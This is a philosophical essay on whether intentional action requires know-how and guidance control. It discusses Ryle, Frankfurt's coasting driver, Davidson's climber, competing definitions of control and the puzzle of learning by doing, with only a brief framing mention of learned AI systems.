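# Whether knowing how to act requires guidance control, and how this applies to learned systems

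## Intentional action, knowing how, and guidance

Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim, bake bread or play a sonata. Intentional action is what a person does on purpose. Philosophers have long thought that the two go together, and many add guidance, which is an agent's steering of its own behaviour while it is under way. An agent guides its behaviour by adjusting it, stopping it, or just staying ready to do either. How the three fit together is an old question in the philosophy of action and the theory of knowledge. It now also arises for learned systems, which are artificial systems whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than by hand, called parameters or weights.

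The best-known illustration comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A clown trips and tumbles, and a clumsy man trips and tumbles in the same way. The two falls may look exactly alike, but the clown has rehearsed his, picks his moment, makes sure the children are watching and takes care not to get hurt, while the clumsy man simply falls. According to Ryle, the audience applauds the tumble they can see, as an exercise of skill, and not a second, hidden performance inside the clown's head. He held that a skill is a disposition, or a bundle of dispositions, rather than an event.

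The clumsy man never meant to fall, but a case from Kearl (2023), *What we know when we act*, suggests that someone can mean to do something, and do it, without doing it intentionally. Al, who has never played darts, enters a bar competition after his second beer, fully intending to win. He makes some arm movements that, for all he knows, resemble those of real players, and the dart lands in the bullseye. Every later throw goes astray and he loses badly. Al meant to hit the bullseye and did, yet the usual verdict, which Kearl accepts, is that he did not hit it intentionally.

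Al's hit was still an action. He threw the dart on purpose, trying to hit the middle, and "hitting the bullseye" is a further description of that same throw. If somebody had shoved him towards the board, or if he had sneezed with the dart in his hand, a bullseye would have been something that happened to him. His throw was intentional under the description "throwing the dart" but not under the description "hitting the bullseye". Whether someone acted intentionally is always a question about an action under some description, and many puzzles in this area come from switching descriptions partway through.

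Al did not know how to hit a bullseye. He also lacked control, in the broad sense of a relation between an agent's plan and its behaviour that makes success no accident. And presumably he could not have told a good throw from a bad one in time to correct it. Since he lacked all three, we cannot tell from this case which of them matters. Ryle described a soldier who scores a bull's eye, leaving us to wonder whether it was luck. If it was skill, Ryle said, the soldier can get on or near the target again when the wind rises or the range changes, and if his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably land closer to the target, whereas Al's throws did not improve in this way.

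### Knowing how, knowing that, and being able

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, for instance that Turin is in Italy. Know-how at least seems different, as an example from Kearl illustrates. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically starts by steering left, though most competent cyclists will say the opposite. Billy, who rides well, explains that you begin a right turn by steering right, then gets on his bike to demonstrate and steers left without noticing. His brother Willy has memorised everything Billy told him but has never ridden, so if he makes the turn, it is beginner's luck. Billy knows how to turn a bike even though what he says about it is false.

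Billy may know the relevant fact without being able to put it into words, so his case doesn't show that know-how has nothing to do with knowing facts. The main dispute about know-how is over whether it involves this kind of knowledge.

Intellectualism is the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. On a common version, you know how to swim if there is a way of swimming that you know you could use yourself.

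Anti-intellectualism is the view that know-how is not a kind of propositional knowledge. Its defenders usually take know-how to be an ability or a set of dispositions.

In *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Small (2017) argues that histories of the dispute misread Ryle when they cast him as the founding anti-intellectualist, as they tend to do. On Small's reading, Ryle was chiefly asking what makes an action intelligent, and he wanted a middle course between the view that intelligence comes from prior thinking and the view that skill is mere automatic habit. This reading matters here because the question of whether know-how requires guidance control is closer to Ryle's question than to the question of what kind of knowledge know-how is.

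Being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells a case from Katherine Hawley in which Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking does it. Joe is actually annoyed by the way she taps on her cigarette packet whenever she smokes, which she does without noticing, and does not mind the smoke. Susie succeeds every time she tries, so she has the ability to annoy Joe, but she does not know how to annoy him because she is wrong about how she does it.

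Whether know-how requires ability depends on the kind of ability. A pianist who loses her arms in an accident cannot play, but she still seems to know how. One reply is that she has lost the circumstantial ability to play as she now is but has kept the general ability to play. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, traces the idea behind this reply to Hawley. On this view, know-how guarantees success only in the relevant circumstances, which are usually the normal ones, and for the pianist those include having arms.

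Know-how can be more or less specific in the same way. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) gives the example of a driver on perilously icy roads. She still knows how to drive in ordinary conditions but may not know how to drive in these. If she gets home, whether she knew how to do what she did depends on whether what she did was drive home or drive home over ice. An argument that shifts from general to specific know-how can make almost any agent look competent or incompetent.

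A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would shatter if somebody did. Brittleness shows itself in only one way, but Ryle pointed out that many dispositions show themselves in several. A hard object resists denting, rings when struck and makes a ball bounce. He thought skills show themselves in even more varied ways, and that they take more than regularity. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he called neither intelligent. A skilful person is also "ready to detect and correct lapses". We can develop this into the idea of a guidance disposition, a standing tendency to adjust or stop a performance when it departs from what the agent is aiming at.

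### Three claims and how they connect

The supposed links between these notions come down to three claims.

(A) If someone does something intentionally, they know how to do it.

(B) Knowing how to do something is, or includes, a disposition to guide the doing of it.

(C) If someone does something intentionally, they guide it as they do it.

Claim A has the widest support. It is limited to intentional actions because people can do things unintentionally without knowing how to do them. People digest their food without knowing how, as Cath notes, and Susie annoys Joe without knowing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly all sides accept the claim, which slightly overstates the agreement. Kirley, who also accepts it, names Kieran Setiya as a dissenter, and Setiya's counterexample, in which a man defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random, has drawn a good deal of discussion.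 The converse of A is false, since Cath knows how to drop a bowling ball on his foot but has never done it.

Only anti-intellectualists can accept Claim B in its strong form ("is"). An intellectualist can accept the weaker form ("includes") by holding that a person who knows the relevant fact in the right practical way will also tend to correct mistakes.

It is tempting to think that C simply follows from A and B. If acting intentionally takes know-how, and know-how takes a disposition to guide, then surely acting intentionally takes guidance? In fact all that follows is that the agent *has* a disposition to guide. Write I for doing something intentionally, K for knowing how to do it, D for having the guidance disposition and G for actually guiding. Then:

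- A is I → K
- B is K → D
- together they give I → D
- C is I → G

Even given A and B, G does not follow from D. For example, a sleeping swimmer has the disposition to correct her stroke, but she is not guiding anything.

Guidance, as defined above, includes mere readiness to adjust, but that readiness belongs to a particular performance, while a disposition to adjust is a standing fact about the agent. This answers the objection that the disposition is itself a form of guidance. For example, an experienced driver who is deep in an argument with her passenger still has the tendency to correct a drifting car, as she has for twenty years, but she might not correct the drift happening now. C turns on whether she would correct this drift, not on whether she has the general tendency.

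Deriving C requires a stronger version of A. Kearl's position provides the right sort of strengthening: an agent who acts intentionally manifests a certain kind of knowledge in acting, and Kearl takes that knowledge to be a form of know-how. If Kearl is right and know-how simply is a guidance disposition, then every intentional action manifests such a disposition, and C nearly follows. If know-how only includes a guidance disposition, there is still a gap, because someone might exercise one part of their know-how without exercising the rest. Kirley distinguishes the intelligence with which a person selects the means to an end from the intelligence with which they carry those means out. A person could use what they know to choose well, then carry out the action without any readiness to correct it. The derivation cannot assume an answer to whether that would still be intentional action, because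 that is the question C is about.

C does not guarantee A. Piñeros Glasscock's *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How* describes a novice who is learning to cook paella. She has watched an instructor make it, has made it once with his help, and is now trying on her own. Her attempts often go wrong because she overcooks the rice or uses too little stock. This time she takes the right steps and the dish comes out well. It is hard to deny that she cooked it intentionally, because she was guiding the cooking throughout. If she had forgotten to turn on the stove, she would have turned it on when she noticed. If she had spilled some of the water, she would have added more, and if the rice had started to burn, she would have lowered the heat.

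If the paella cook was still learning how to cook paella, then on the face of it she did not yet know how, so A is false and C still stands. Piñeros Glasscock instead proposes that know-how comes in degrees, so that the novice has some and is acquiring more, and he amends A accordingly. On either view, someone who explains the cook's success by her guidance can consistently reject A as it stands. The cook is a more informative case than Al because she clearly has guidance, whether or not she has know-how, while Al had neither.

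### Two uses of "guidance control"

Philosophers use the phrase "guidance control" in two senses. One goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who in 1978 explained action in terms of movement under the agent's guidance. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) applies the phrase to later theories on this model, which distinguish actions from mere bodily movements without appealing to psychological states as causes of action. In this sense, guidance control is the control an agent exercises by guiding what it does, and this is the sense relevant to claims B and C.

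The other use belongs to the theory of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) hold, roughly, that an agent has guidance control of an action when the process that leads to it, which they call a mechanism, is the agent's own and responds to reasons. They count a mechanism as the agent's own if the agent has taken responsibility for mechanisms of that kind and so sees himself or herself as the author of what they produce. The condition is meant to identify the control a person needs to be morally responsible, and it does not mention correcting a movement in progress.

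Having guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is close to actually guiding the action, but either can occur without the other. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, assumes for the sake of argument that the first amounts to the second. A man who presses a button to sound a false alarm can adjust almost nothing once his finger is moving, yet he may be fully responsible, because the process that led him to press it was his own and would have responded to a good reason not to. A toddler chasing a ball changes course at every bounce, but nobody would hold her responsible for where she ends up.

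## How an agent guides what it is doing

An agent guides its behaviour by representing an aim, tracking how the behaviour is going, registering any departure from the aim, and then adjusting the behaviour or stopping. For example, a toddler chasing a bouncing ball wants the ball, watches where it is, notices when it has bounced away from where she is heading, and turns. She is guiding her steps, even though she may not be responsible for where she ends up.

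Without an aim, there is nothing for an agent to depart from. *Guidance and Belief* (2009) gives the example of a philosopher typing a paper. The typing is an action, but the noise it makes is only an effect. If the keys grew louder, the philosopher would have nothing to correct, because no particular noise was the aim. An agent can also have an aim but lack another part of guidance. A driver who shuts her eyes still has an aim but has stopped tracking, and a driver who stares at the road may fail to notice a slow drift. Her passenger may notice the drift at once but be unable to correct it because the wheel is out of reach.

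### A drifting car

Suppose a crosswind pushes a car 0.1 m to the left every second. If nobody corrects it, the car is 2 m off its line after 20 seconds. Now suppose that each second the driver removes half of the existing deviation before the next drift comes. If x(t) is the deviation in metres after t seconds, then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.1

Starting from zero, the deviation goes 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on, settling at 0.2 m, where the half she removes each second equals the 0.1 m the wind adds. If the wind adds d each second and the driver removes a fraction k of the deviation, the car settles at d/k. A driver who removes only a tenth ends up 1 m off. Stronger corrections help up to a point, but if she corrected by two and a half times the deviation, she would overshoot and the car would swing wider each time.

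So a driver can guide a car well without ever having it exactly on its line. Her steering keeps errors from piling up. If a sudden gust pushes the car an extra metre to the left, she has corrected half of that metre after one second and all but about 6 cm after four.

A more relaxed driver might do nothing until the car is half a metre out. For the first four seconds, her car follows the same path as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. The two drivers differ only in what they would do next, yet only the first is guiding her car.

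### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Frankfurt's theory of action, set out in "The Problem of Action", rests on this difference. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and may never touch the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the driver was still guiding the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively (quoted in Di Nucci 2013, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control and thinks that a theory of action needs one, because if controlling were always something we did, explaining action by control would be explaining action by action.

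Frankfurt argued against causal theories of action, which hold that a movement is an action if it has the right mental causes, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. According to Logan Carter's *The Coast is Not Clear* (2023), Frankfurt objected that on these theories an action and a mere happening need not differ at all while they are going on, since the difference lies in their past. Someone in the middle of acting would then have to know that they are acting from how the movement came about, not from awareness of what is happening now.

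Some movements that correct themselves are not actions. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, and whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustments. The second condition excludes a stream that flows round a boulder and carries on downhill, because gravity and the boulder explain both the obstruction and the detour. When a crosswind pushes a car to the left, however, the wind does not explain why the wheel turns to the right.

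Pupils pass this test because they widen when the light fades, but this widening is not an action. According to Frankfurt, a mechanism inside the person guides the pupils, whereas the person guides their own actions. He drew the same distinction for spiders, so the guidance he had in mind can't depend on deliberation. Claim C, that people guide whatever they do intentionally, needs more than this distinction, because a person can guide an arm's movement without guiding everything it brings about.

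The difference between guidance by a person and guidance by a mechanism is hard to explain, since some mechanism must also be at work when a person guides an arm. We cannot say that the person guides that mechanism too, because we would then have to ask how, and the same question would keep arising without end. Frankfurt answered that when we act, the working of the mechanism is our guidance. This leaves open which mechanisms count as our guidance when they work. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, looks to the states that direct the behaviour. He thinks that intentions and beliefs belong to the agent and that states of the early visual system do not, but he admits that he is relying on an intuitive grasp of the distinction.

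Alfred Mele attacked the coasting example in 1997. In one of his versions, which Logan Carter recounts, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he ever decided to intervene. He never does, so the demon never acts. The driver still seems to be coasting on purpose, yet he is in no position to intervene. In another version, a reckless driver has resolved to coast no matter what, so he is not prepared to intervene either. Mele holds that the coasting is an action partly because the driver's desire and intention to coast help to cause it.

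The demon is especially awkward for Frankfurt, who used much the same device in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, concludes that the 1969 argument and the guidance theory are incompatible. A defender of guidance could reply that the demon masks the driver's guidance without removing it, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it would not break if dropped. The driver still has an aim, still watches the road and would still notice a swerve, and the demon would only prevent the driver from correcting it.

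Logan Carter responds to the case of the reckless driver by taking "prepared" to mean only "able". Although the driver has resolved never to stop, he is still able to, since he might brake if he saw his family in the road. But this reading sets too low a standard for guidance, since even the driver arguing with her passenger would count as guiding her car while failing to notice that it is drifting. It seems better to ask what the reckless driver would do if the car began to swerve onto the verge. If he would steer it back so that he could go on coasting, he is guiding it, despite his resolution. If he would let it go, he may still be to blame for the crash, but it is doubtful that he is guiding the car.

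### The climber's grip

Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of causal theories, raised a difficulty for them in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip gives way. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, in which a mental state causes the intended result in too accidental a way for the result to be intentional.

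In the climber's case, the accident comes between the mental state and the movement, but an accident can also come after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

Requiring guidance seems likely to exclude the climber's case, because his want and belief have their whole effect before his hand opens. If he changed his mind as his fingers began to slip, they would go on slipping. He may feel the rope going, but nothing he notices makes any difference to his hand. Di Nucci argues that these examples are convincing because the agent lacks control, and that a theory which mentions only the causes of a movement must therefore leave something out.

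A causal theorist can try to account for the missing control by adding a requirement. Mele and Paul Moser, for instance, require the agent to follow a plan that the intention contains. The man with the rifle does not meet this requirement, because he planned for the bullet to kill his enemy and his plan did not include the pigs. Di Nucci replies that even a very detailed plan cannot guarantee control. He imagines Ian, who plans the exact path of a bullet through Jen's forehead and fires. Halfway there, an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and steers it along that same path. Everything goes according to plan, but Di Nucci judges that the superhero killed Jen, not Ian.

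This is a good example against Mele and Moser, but it also raises a problem for Di Nucci's own diagnosis. He says that Ian kills Jen intentionally only if he controls the events that led directly to her death, including the bullet. But no marksman can steer a bullet once it has left the barrel, so if controlling the bullet means guiding it, nobody has ever shot anyone intentionally. Ian must therefore lack something other than the power to steer the bullet. Presumably, his aim does not explain why the bullet arrived where it did.

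Guidance can also go wrong the way the climber's letting go did. Suppose a driver notices that her car has drifted, panics and jerks her arm, which happens to put the car back on its line. She had an aim, she noticed the drift, and noticing it caused a movement that corrected it, but only by luck. Shepherd raises a similar objection against Wayne Wu, who explains control by how an intention directs attention. Any mechanism a theory picks out might work by accident on some occasion. To say what is wrong in the driver's case, we have to look beyond this one correction to what she would do if the drift were larger or went the other way.

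### Three definitions of control

Definitions of control differ over which of these other possibilities matter. John Bishop (1989) held that an agent exercises control if and only if the causal link from intention to matching behaviour is sensitive, meaning that over a sufficiently wide range of differences, if the agent had intended something different, the behaviour would have differed correspondingly. The climber fails this test because, had he intended to let go one finger at a time, his nerves would presumably have made him drop the rope in the same way.

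Shepherd defines an agent's degree of control as its rate of success across a well-chosen set of circumstances, with its plan held fixed. In his example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. Of these, 11 hit it and 82 land within five inches of it, so Bill's control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for getting within five inches.

Exercising control on a particular occasion takes more than having it. Shepherd requires the behaviour to match the plan about as well as is normal for that agent in that type of situation. The plan must also be among the behaviour's causes, and the causal route must be one that produces such a match often enough. The climber's want and belief cause his hand to open, but they do so through an attack of nerves, which might as easily have made him grip harder.

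Markos Valaris proposed a stricter condition in 2021, which J. Adam Carter and Shepherd (2023) discuss alongside the other two in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*. You are doing something with control only if you also do it in all the relevant counterfactual cases in which you attempt it. The climber fails this condition too, because in some nearby case he would try to let go and freeze. Valaris (2026) now explains control as a capacity for a practical kind of knowledge, and Beddor and Pavese also define control in terms of knowledge in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*.

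The definitions give different results for people whose abilities are narrow. Shepherd discusses a man, invented by Erasmus Mayr, who can wiggle his ears but can't vary how he wiggles them. A slightly different intention would not have produced a different wiggle, so his control is doubtful on Bishop's definition. He clearly has some control on Shepherd's definition, because he can wiggle his ears repeatedly. A second man normally can't wiggle his ears, but one day he tries to and they wiggle by a fluke. Shepherd's definition distinguishes the two men because the second could not repeat his success.

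Shepherd also imagines an agent who could carry out one plan in almost any conditions but not even a slight variation on it. He thinks she can exercise control as long as she sticks to the plan. In his view, Bishop has described a more demanding kind of control, which covers many versions of a plan and which people acquire as they become skilled. This distinction seems fair. A golfer who can only hit the ball straight has some control over it, though less than one who can also bend it left or right.

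Applying Shepherd's definition requires someone to choose a set of circumstances, and that choice can determine the result. His example is Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Tormund does badly across circumstances that share his anxiety, but well across those in which he is well rested. To judge a particular performance, Shepherd starts from the actual occasion and defines the set by everything causally relevant about it, including both Tormund's anxiety and how well rested he is. He compares this to building a causal model of a complex system, and accepts that such models will often be rough.

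Valaris's definition has a similar problem with the word "relevant", and a further one with "all". Shepherd notes that the best free-throw shooters in basketball miss 5 to 10 percent of their shots in games. If those misses count as relevant cases, then even these players never sink a free throw with control. If they don't count, we need a reason for excluding them other than that the shots missed. Shepherd's definition avoids this problem because it treats control as a matter of degree, so it is the most useful one for things that people do well but not perfectly.

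None of these definitions includes correction. Shepherd accepts that an agent can succeed reliably and without deviance while correcting nothing. He describes an angel balancing so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. The angel's intentions produce random movements, so whenever it intends to fall, it falls. Guidance is apparently not the only way to get behaviour to match a plan reliably.

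### Actions too fast to correct

Since the angel needs no skill, a dart throw is a better test. Once the player's arm is moving forward, she has very little time to change the throw, though how little is a question for experiments. After she releases the dart, she can't change the throw at all. Actions that run by themselves once begun are called ballistic, as in the title of Stout's (2018) chapter *Ballistic Action*.

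Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, finds a common core in what philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by control, and identifies it with Frankfurt's guidance. On her account, a person guides an action if they can refrain from it, stop it, and adjust it depending on how it develops. A dart player can refrain from throwing, but once she has thrown, she can't stop or adjust the throw. Yet a professional who aims at the triple twenty and hits it surely does so on purpose.

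Engineers call behaviour closed loop if feedback adjusts it as it happens, and open loop if it runs without feedback. If the driver in the earlier example knew that the wind pushed her car 0.1 m to the left each second, she could set the wheel at an angle that exactly cancelled the push, and then shut her eyes. Her deviation would stay at zero, which is better than the 0.2 m she managed by correcting. But if the wind rose and pushed the car 0.15 m each second, she would drift 0.05 m a second, and after 20 seconds she would be 1 m out and still drifting. A driver who kept removing half the deviation would settle at 0.3 m. Open-loop control can be excellent while conditions stay as the agent expects, as they usually do during a dart throw because it is so short.

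The player can guide a game of darts by aiming her next dart higher if the first lands low. Someone who wants to keep Claim C might appeal to this longer action, but the question was about hitting the triple twenty with this dart. Suppose a fire alarm ends the game after her first throw. If she hit what she was aiming at, she hit it intentionally, even though she never threw a second dart.

Preparation looks more promising, although it involves guiding how one gets ready to throw rather than the throw itself. Shepherd suggests that a professional has a larger and subtler stock of plans than an amateur, perhaps covering his stance, finger position, the feel of his arm and the direction of his attention. He can check and correct each of these, and lower his arm if something feels wrong. Frankfurt insisted that whether a person guides a movement does not depend on its antecedents, so his followers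 can't appeal to preparation without giving up much of what distinguished his theory from causal theories. Preparation doesn't guarantee control either. Al, the beginner who hit the bullseye after his second beer, could have spent ten minutes adjusting his stance and still have hit it by luck.

The remaining reply is that the player controls her throw without correcting it. Bishop can say that if she had aimed at the bullseye instead, her arm would have moved differently. Shepherd can point out that throws like hers regularly land on or near the target, and Valaris could agree if the player's occasional misses are not among the relevant cases. Al does not qualify, since his other throws all missed. Shepherd's definition also explains the bullet case. A marksman controls where his bullet goes, although he can't touch it after firing, because shots like his reliably hit the target. Ian's shot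 hit only because a stranger, the superhero, helped him. If the superhero helped with every shot, the help would look more like power steering, and it would be less obvious that Ian wasn't the one hitting the target.

Even a player who seldom succeeds may have some control. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4 percent of the time. If the same causal route produces both the hits and the misses, he counts them all as free of deviance and attributes the difference partly to luck. On this view, Bill's bullseyes and near misses are equally good exercises of his skill, which seems right. Shepherd says that intentional action takes a "sufficient degree" of control, but he does not specify how much, so he leaves open how much luck an intentional hit can involve.

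If there is control without correction, then Claim C is false of throws, shots and anything else that is over before a correction could take effect. One could rescue the claim by letting "guidance" include setting up a movement that then runs by itself. This has some plausibility, because the skill often lies in the setting-up, but it drops the readiness to adjust or stop, which was all that distinguished the relaxed driver from the sleeping one. It seems better to limit the claim to actions that last long enough for the agent to notice a mistake and respond to it. That still covers much of what people do on purpose, including driving home and cooking paella.

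## Whether acting intentionally requires knowing how

Claim A is that, necessarily, anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Because the claim is about what is necessary, a single possible case of intentional action without know-how would refute it, however far-fetched. Claim A may hold for actions that do not fit claim C, which is about guidance. For example, a professional darts player who hits the triple twenty knows how to throw the dart, although she cannot correct it in flight.

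### The argument from luck

People often roll sixes, but nobody rolls a six intentionally with a fair die. Piñeros Glasscock thinks claim A offers the attractive explanation that nobody knows how to roll a six. He then imagines a man who can see things in slow motion and has learned exactly when to let go of the die to get one. This man knows how to roll a six, and we would not hesitate to say that he rolls one intentionally. Know-how and intentional action therefore seem to be present or absent together.

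But the man has gained control over the die as well as know-how, and control alone might explain the change. Carter and Shepherd think that control explains know-how, not the other way round. In their example, Jim has heard of three routes up a climbing wall and believes he can manage them all, though two are beyond him. He knows how to climb the wall only by the route on which he has enough control. Even if they are right that know-how requires control, and intentional action requires it too, Claim A does not follow, just as sledging does not require skiing although both require snow.

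Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, connects control to knowledge more directly. One of her examples is Cindy, who wrongly believes that someone has rigged a lottery for her and that the ticket in front of her will win. She buys it and it wins by pure chance. Cindy meant to win and her plan went smoothly, but she did not win intentionally. Pavese's general argument runs as follows:

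- If an action is intentional, it is under the agent's control.
- If a success is too lucky, it is not under the agent's control.
- If someone acts on a belief about how to do something, and that belief is true only by luck, their success is too lucky.
- So a person who acts on such a belief does not succeed intentionally.

She counts a success as too lucky if the agent would have failed in many similar situations in which they tried. Everyone fails in some of these situations, as when a gust of wind catches an archer's arrow. Someone whose belief is true only by luck will also fail in those where the belief is false.

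Pavese combines this conclusion with claim A to support intellectualism. She thinks that if everyone who acts intentionally has both know-how and knowledge of the means, the best explanation is that know-how involves that knowledge. Yuri Cath uses claim A to argue against intellectualism. In his example, which Pavese discusses, Bob trains in a flight simulator. He doesn't know that his instructor is a malicious impostor who has put a randomising device in the controls. By chance, the device changes nothing and the impostor's advice is all correct. Bob's beliefs about flying are therefore true, but only by luck, so they are not knowledge. Cath judges that Bob could still fly a real plane intentionally. By claim A, Bob would then know how to fly, so know-how would not be propositional knowledge.

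Pavese denies that Bob's flying would be intentional. Who is right depends on which situations count as similar. If we vary Bob's training, he often learns the wrong thing and crashes. If we keep what he learned and vary the weather and the plane, he does as well as any other new pilot. A pilot's control seems to depend on what he can do now, not on how easily someone might have taught him badly, so Cath's verdict looks better. The same test still excludes Cindy, because she nearly always loses if we keep her belief and vary the draw.

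Both of them accept claim A, as do many others on each side of the dispute over intellectualism, but their agreement may be weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. In *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, Habgood-Coote points out that the dispute isn't about knowledge such as how coffee smells. He suggests identifying the relevant kind of knowledge by its practical features, one of which is that intentional action requires it. To the extent that philosophers use claim A to specify what they mean by know-how, their agreement shows that they are discussing the same topic, not that they have discovered something about it.

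### Intending without knowing how

Habgood-Coote (2018) argues in *Knowledge-How is the Norm of Intention* that people should intend to do something only if they know how to do it. For example, a host tells his French neighbours that he will make them coq au vin. He buys the ingredients and gets up early, then realises that he does not know how to make it and serves cottage pie instead. Habgood-Coote says we can criticise the host's plan because he lacked this know-how, even though the dish was a good way to impress the neighbours and was not physically beyond him. Kieran Setiya had already argued for a similar view, on which an intention involves beliefs about what one is going to do, and know-how entitles a person to those beliefs.

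The way people talk about plans fits this norm. If a woman says she is going to build a bicycle, a friend can object that she doesn't know how. A man can get out of mowing stripes into a lawn by saying he doesn't know how. Habgood-Coote also considers a lottery in which every losing ticket admits its holder to an excellent party. A ticket holder has good reason to want to lose, yet it would be odd for her to *intend* to lose. Long odds can't explain this, since she will almost certainly lose. Habgood-Coote's explanation is that she can't know how to lose a fair lottery, because she has no control over it. But her lack of control alone might explain the oddity.

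Even if the norm is correct, claim A does not follow from it, because people can break norms. Timothy Williamson holds that we should assert only what we know, but someone who asserts a guess has still asserted it. In the same way, a person might form an intention they shouldn't have and still carry it out intentionally. Habgood-Coote adds that claim A is implausible if people start acting intentionally as soon as they form an intention. On that view, the host was already making coq au vin intentionally while buying the chicken.

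The norm also needs an exception for people who plan to learn. A man who can't dance may reasonably intend to dance the tango at his wedding in six months. Habgood-Coote therefore revises the norm so that people need only know how to do whatever their plan leaves them to work out. The groom plans to learn the tango and then dance it, so for now he only has to know how to learn it. The revised norm still rules out some plans. Habgood-Coote says that he knows how to learn to run a marathon in under four hours, because any running coach could tell him, but not in under two and a half, because he wouldn't know which coaches were good enough.

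The groom is not a counterexample to claim A, because he should know how to tango by the time he does it. People who are practising are a harder case, because they are doing something they have not yet learned to do. Habgood-Coote's solution is that they should intend only to try. But learners sometimes succeed, and we then have to decide whether they did so intentionally.

### Learning by doing

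Piñeros Glasscock presents the difficulty as a puzzle about three claims, each plausible by itself:

- While someone is learning how to do something, they do not know how to do it.
- Learners sometimes do intentionally what they are learning how to do.
- Anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it.

These can't all be true. If the paella novice cooked her dish intentionally while she was still learning, she would both know and not know how to cook it.

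One could deny that she cooked the rice intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock replies that each of her steps serves the next. She turns on the stove to heat the pot, and heats the pot to cook the rice. She is also ready to correct mistakes, unlike Donald Davidson's carbon copier, who presses hard on the top sheet and hopes all ten copies will be legible.

Another option is to give up claim A, as Setiya did because of the man who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random. Piñeros Glasscock compares this man with someone whose bomb will be disarmed only if a mechanised die lands on six. This person rolls a six and survives, but clearly does not disarm the bomb intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock thinks the two cases have the same structure, so the man who cuts the wire does not defuse his bomb intentionally either.

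One man is lucky in which wire he picks and the other in how the die lands, but Cindy's lottery suggests that this difference doesn't matter. Suppose the organisers had drawn the winning number and sealed it in an envelope before she bought her ticket. Her luck would then lie entirely in which ticket she picked, like the first man's luck in picking a wire, and she still would not have won intentionally.

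Piñeros Glasscock also tries to explain why people are tempted to say that the man defused the bomb intentionally, using a distinction from Gareth Evans. Someone who visits a radio station to complain may be told that he wants to see Mr X of the legal department. In one sense he does, even if he has never heard of Mr X or of legal departments. Perhaps the man with the bomb acts intentionally only in a similarly loose sense. The comparison with the die is a better argument than this one, which is not very convincing because the visitor has no thought of Mr X, whereas the man with the bomb is thinking of little except defusing it.

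Setiya proposed a weaker principle: a person who does something intentionally either knows how to do it or knows how to do something else by which they do it. The man knows how to cut a wire, and the paella cook knows how to boil rice, so this principle would solve the puzzle. Piñeros Glasscock objects that some actions are not done by doing anything else. He imagines an actor learning a historical figure's characteristic frown, who often gets it wrong but manages it while filming a scene. The actor seems to have made the frown intentionally, although he was still learning it and didn't make it by doing anything simpler. Setiya's principle also doesn't explain why nobody rolls a six intentionally, as the stronger principle did, because anyone can know how to roll a die.

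Piñeros Glasscock's own solution is that know-how comes in degrees. Two of the claims then change to say that a learner does not *fully* know how, and that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it *to some degree*. On this view, a complete beginner can only try to make a paella, because she has no know-how. Where a skill has no upper limit, even a master can go on learning.

This answer fits the cook well, but "to some degree" needs a lower limit. The man with the bomb knows that cutting a wire will defuse it, which is part of a correct answer to how to defuse it. If that counts as knowing how to some degree, the amended claim no longer explains why his success was not intentional. Piñeros Glasscock notices a similar problem for Pavese's account of partial know-how. Going out of the front door is part of getting to almost anywhere, but people don't partly know how to get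 to a place just because they know that. He suggests that Pavese's account might need a lower limit, and the amended claim seems to need one too. A natural limit would be enough know-how for success not to be a fluke, but that brings back Shepherd's unanswered question of how much control is sufficient.

### Two batters

Carter and Shepherd argue that control does not require know-how. One of their examples is a baseball player called Ichiro, who gets a hit 35 percent of the time against left-handed pitchers who throw fastballs. Nobody in the league does better against them, but he manages only 15 percent against everyone else. Tonight he faces a left-hander who throws a fastball, and he gets a hit. Carter and Shepherd find it plausible that he did so intentionally and with control, although he lacks general know-how about hitting baseballs. They compare him to someone who doesn't know how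 to speak Finnish but knows one question and its answer in the language, and happens to be asked that question.

This refutes claim A only if claim A requires general know-how. Ichiro does know how to hit a left-hander's fastball, which is what he did. And if know-how comes in degrees, this may not refute even the general version of the claim, since a batter who succeeds 15 percent of the time presumably knows more about hitting than someone who has never held a bat.

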